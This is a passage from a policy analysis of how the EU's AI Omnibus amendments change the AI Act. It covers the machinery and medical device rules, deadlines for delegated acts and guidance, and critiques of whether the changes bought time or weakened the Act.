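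The European Union gave the Commission this power for five years from 27 July 2026, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Makers will therefore probably have further chances for relief after the deadline of 2 August 2027. If a revised sectoral law later gained its own rules on training data, the Commission could reconsider whether makers still needed to follow those in the AI Act.

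By August 2027, the Commission must compare the AI Act with medical device laws that Parliament and the Council may still be revising. If the revision reduces independent checks, the Commission will find it harder to show that the device laws are equivalent to the AI Act. If the revision moves the device laws to Section B, a delegated act for medical devices will be unnecessary.

### Machinery and the question of a gap

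The new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but the AI requirements that the Commission must add to it through delegated acts need not apply until 2 August 2028. The Commission had not adopted these acts by early August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies workplace risks. EUROGIP thinks the effect of the transfer will depend on what the acts contain and how they adapt the AI requirements to machines.

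Companies will sell machines under the new law for more than eighteen months without the extra requirements. The transfer to Section B did not cause this, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for every embedded system. AI in medical devices, toys and lifts will not have to meet them before August 2028 either.

Machinery law also continues to apply in the meantime, as EUROGIP points out. A company that sells a robot in March 2027 must assess the risk that the arm will hit someone and make sure the stop function works reliably. The rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply too, but they don't cover the many models that finish learning before they go on sale.

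The option to rely on AI Act standards will be of little use to machinery makers at first, because those standards are mostly unfinished and machinery law so far contains few AI requirements for them to satisfy.

The more serious danger is that the Commission misses the deadline of 2 August 2028. EU law required it to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law by missing that date, but the Commission still didn't adopt the criteria until September 2017. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the 2028 date is meant to avoid "a legal gap", but the law provides no fallback if the Commission misses it.

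A veto would also work differently for machinery. If Parliament blocks a limit under Article 2(13), the AI Act's duties continue to apply in full. If it blocks the machinery requirements because they are too weak, robot makers will face no additional AI requirements until the Commission produces a new version. Critics would therefore have a strong reason to let even weak requirements pass.

Nine organisations, including Amnesty International and EDRi, object to the transfer itself in a joint analysis summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They argue that machinery law deals with physical safety and was never meant to cover the full range of AI risks. AI in machines can also affect how fast people work, which tasks they get, how closely employers monitor them and whether they can challenge a decision. The organisations fear that companies will describe such functions as optimisation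 or quality control, making their effect on workers' rights harder to see.

Annex III addresses part of this worry. Software that monitors and evaluates workers, or assigns tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, is high-risk because of that use. If it is built into a machine but has no safety role, the transfer does not affect it, and its maker and the employer must follow the AI Act directly from December 2027. The critics have a stronger case where a system has a safety role. A camera that stops the robot arm and also records how often each worker comes too close could fall under both routes, and the amended Act does not make clear whether the Annex III duties still apply. A robot that sets the pace of a production line without evaluating anyone may fall outside Annex III.

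*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the regulation's lesser-known clauses, describes the protection for machinery as moved rather than dropped. That fairly describes what the legislators intended, but rules can be lost in drafting when they are moved. Civil aviation, for example, was already in Section B. The Omnibus extended the duty to take AI requirements into account to seven more articles of the aviation law, but left out Articles 28 and 54, the two that Spain's aviation authority had asked about.

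### How firm are the new dates?

Only another law can move the new start dates. The Omnibus took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, which was fast by EU standards. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a further delay by late March 2027 to move the 2 December 2027 date for hiring software and other stand-alone systems, and by late November 2027 to move the date for AI in products.

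The Commission's "digital fitness check", a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws, would be one occasion to reopen the Act. The Commission plans to complete it in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank. The review would not itself change any law, and it would leave very little time to delay the rules for stand-alone systems. It could more easily lead to changes for embedded systems, whose rules start eight months later.

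The strongest argument for another delay would be a lack of standards, which also justified the first delay. The standards bodies' main visible progress between April and December 2026 was the quality management standard published in October. It helps companies organise their work but does not cover the requirements for the AI system itself in Articles 8 to 15.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, her response to the Commission's original proposal, Laura Caroli thought the debate blamed standards too much, since they are voluntary. She considered the governments' delays a more important problem because the law needs an authority in each country to enforce it.

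The Omnibus did little to solve that problem. It gave companies more time but did not extend the governments' August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Governments that still haven't named them in December 2027 will be more than two years past the deadline, and would find it awkward to cite their own delay as a reason for another postponement.

Guidance could be late as well. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems by 2 February 2026 and was still preparing them in April. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, but it changed what the guidelines have to explain. The Commission may need to revise the safety-component examples it drafted before May to fit the narrower definition.

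Some of the new deadlines for guidance leave companies little time. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must have a plan for monitoring it afterwards. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan, three months before the rules start for stand-alone systems. The Commission must also create the simplified documentation form for smaller companies, but the law sets no date for it.

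Parliament and the Council evidently did not want to postpone these dates again. In a recital, they asked the Commission to have standards, guidance and other support ready in good time "to avoid further delays". But recitals do not bind later legislators. In 2025 the Commission proposed a delay less than nine months before the main deadline, and companies that remember this may hesitate to spend heavily on compliance before mid-2027.

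### Did the Omnibus buy time or weaken the Act?

Raposo argued in September 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's problems without solving them. In her view, most of these problems come from the Act's design. The same standards have to serve hospitals, schools and the police, so a standard that works in one field may be almost meaningless in another. A company that did not know in 2026 which assessments its product needed may still not know when the rules start.

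Her point about notified bodies is especially strong. The Omnibus lets one body check a product under both the AI Act and the product's own law, but this helps only if enough bodies know both fields. A body can apply for both designations at once only where the product's own law provides for a single application, so for some products the relief may depend on another amendment.

Other parts of her argument are weaker. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and she objects that few companies can assess this threshold with confidence. But a developer that trains a model on that scale has to pay for the computing power and will normally keep track of it.

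She also doubts that the new EU-level sandbox will work, partly because the data protection authorities had warned in January that the proposal did not clearly require their involvement. The final law partly addresses that concern. It applies the rules for national sandboxes, which include involving data protection authorities, to the AI Office "where relevant", and it requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on those authorities' role. Her other objection, which still stands, is that companies testing a product in a sandbox receive little in return for the scrutiny. They can avoid fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm they cause.

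In their joint analysis, the nine organisations say the Omnibus did far too much. They would have kept the Act as it was and spent the effort on standards, guidance and enforcement. In their view, when a law is reopened before its main safeguards apply, powerful companies learn to treat implementation as "a second chance" to weaken rules they dislike. They credit the negotiators with saving the public register of systems that providers consider exempt, but regret that it will contain less information.

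The medical device revision gives some support to their warning, since industry lost the argument over devices in May and immediately pursued it in another law. But the example is imperfect, because the Commission had proposed that revision five months before the deal. Manufacturers therefore already had a proposal that could give them what they wanted without reopening the AI Act a second time.

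The organisations also fear that the wider permission to use sensitive data for finding bias will make such data a normal part of AI development. But the conditions are strict. A company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, may not share the sensitive data with anyone else, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The risk is in enforcement, because these checks happen inside companies and outsiders will rarely see whether a company followed the rules.

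Raposo and the organisations disagree most about what protects people. She thinks that when rules are too complex to apply consistently, they protect rights badly and favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time. The organisations think each month without the requirements leaves job applicants, patients and workers exposed. Both can be right, depending on the company. A large supplier of hiring software could have complied with much of the Act in 2026, so the delay left applicants with less protection, while a small firm without standards or legal staff might have complied badly or withdrawn its product.

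The Good Lobby (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for fairer lobbying, suggested that the Omnibus may even have made the rules more complicated. The maker of the cancer software has reason to agree, because besides waiting for standards, it must now follow the Commission's work on Article 2(13), the guidelines on overlapping duties and the revision of medical device law. Any of these three could change what it has to do by August 2028.
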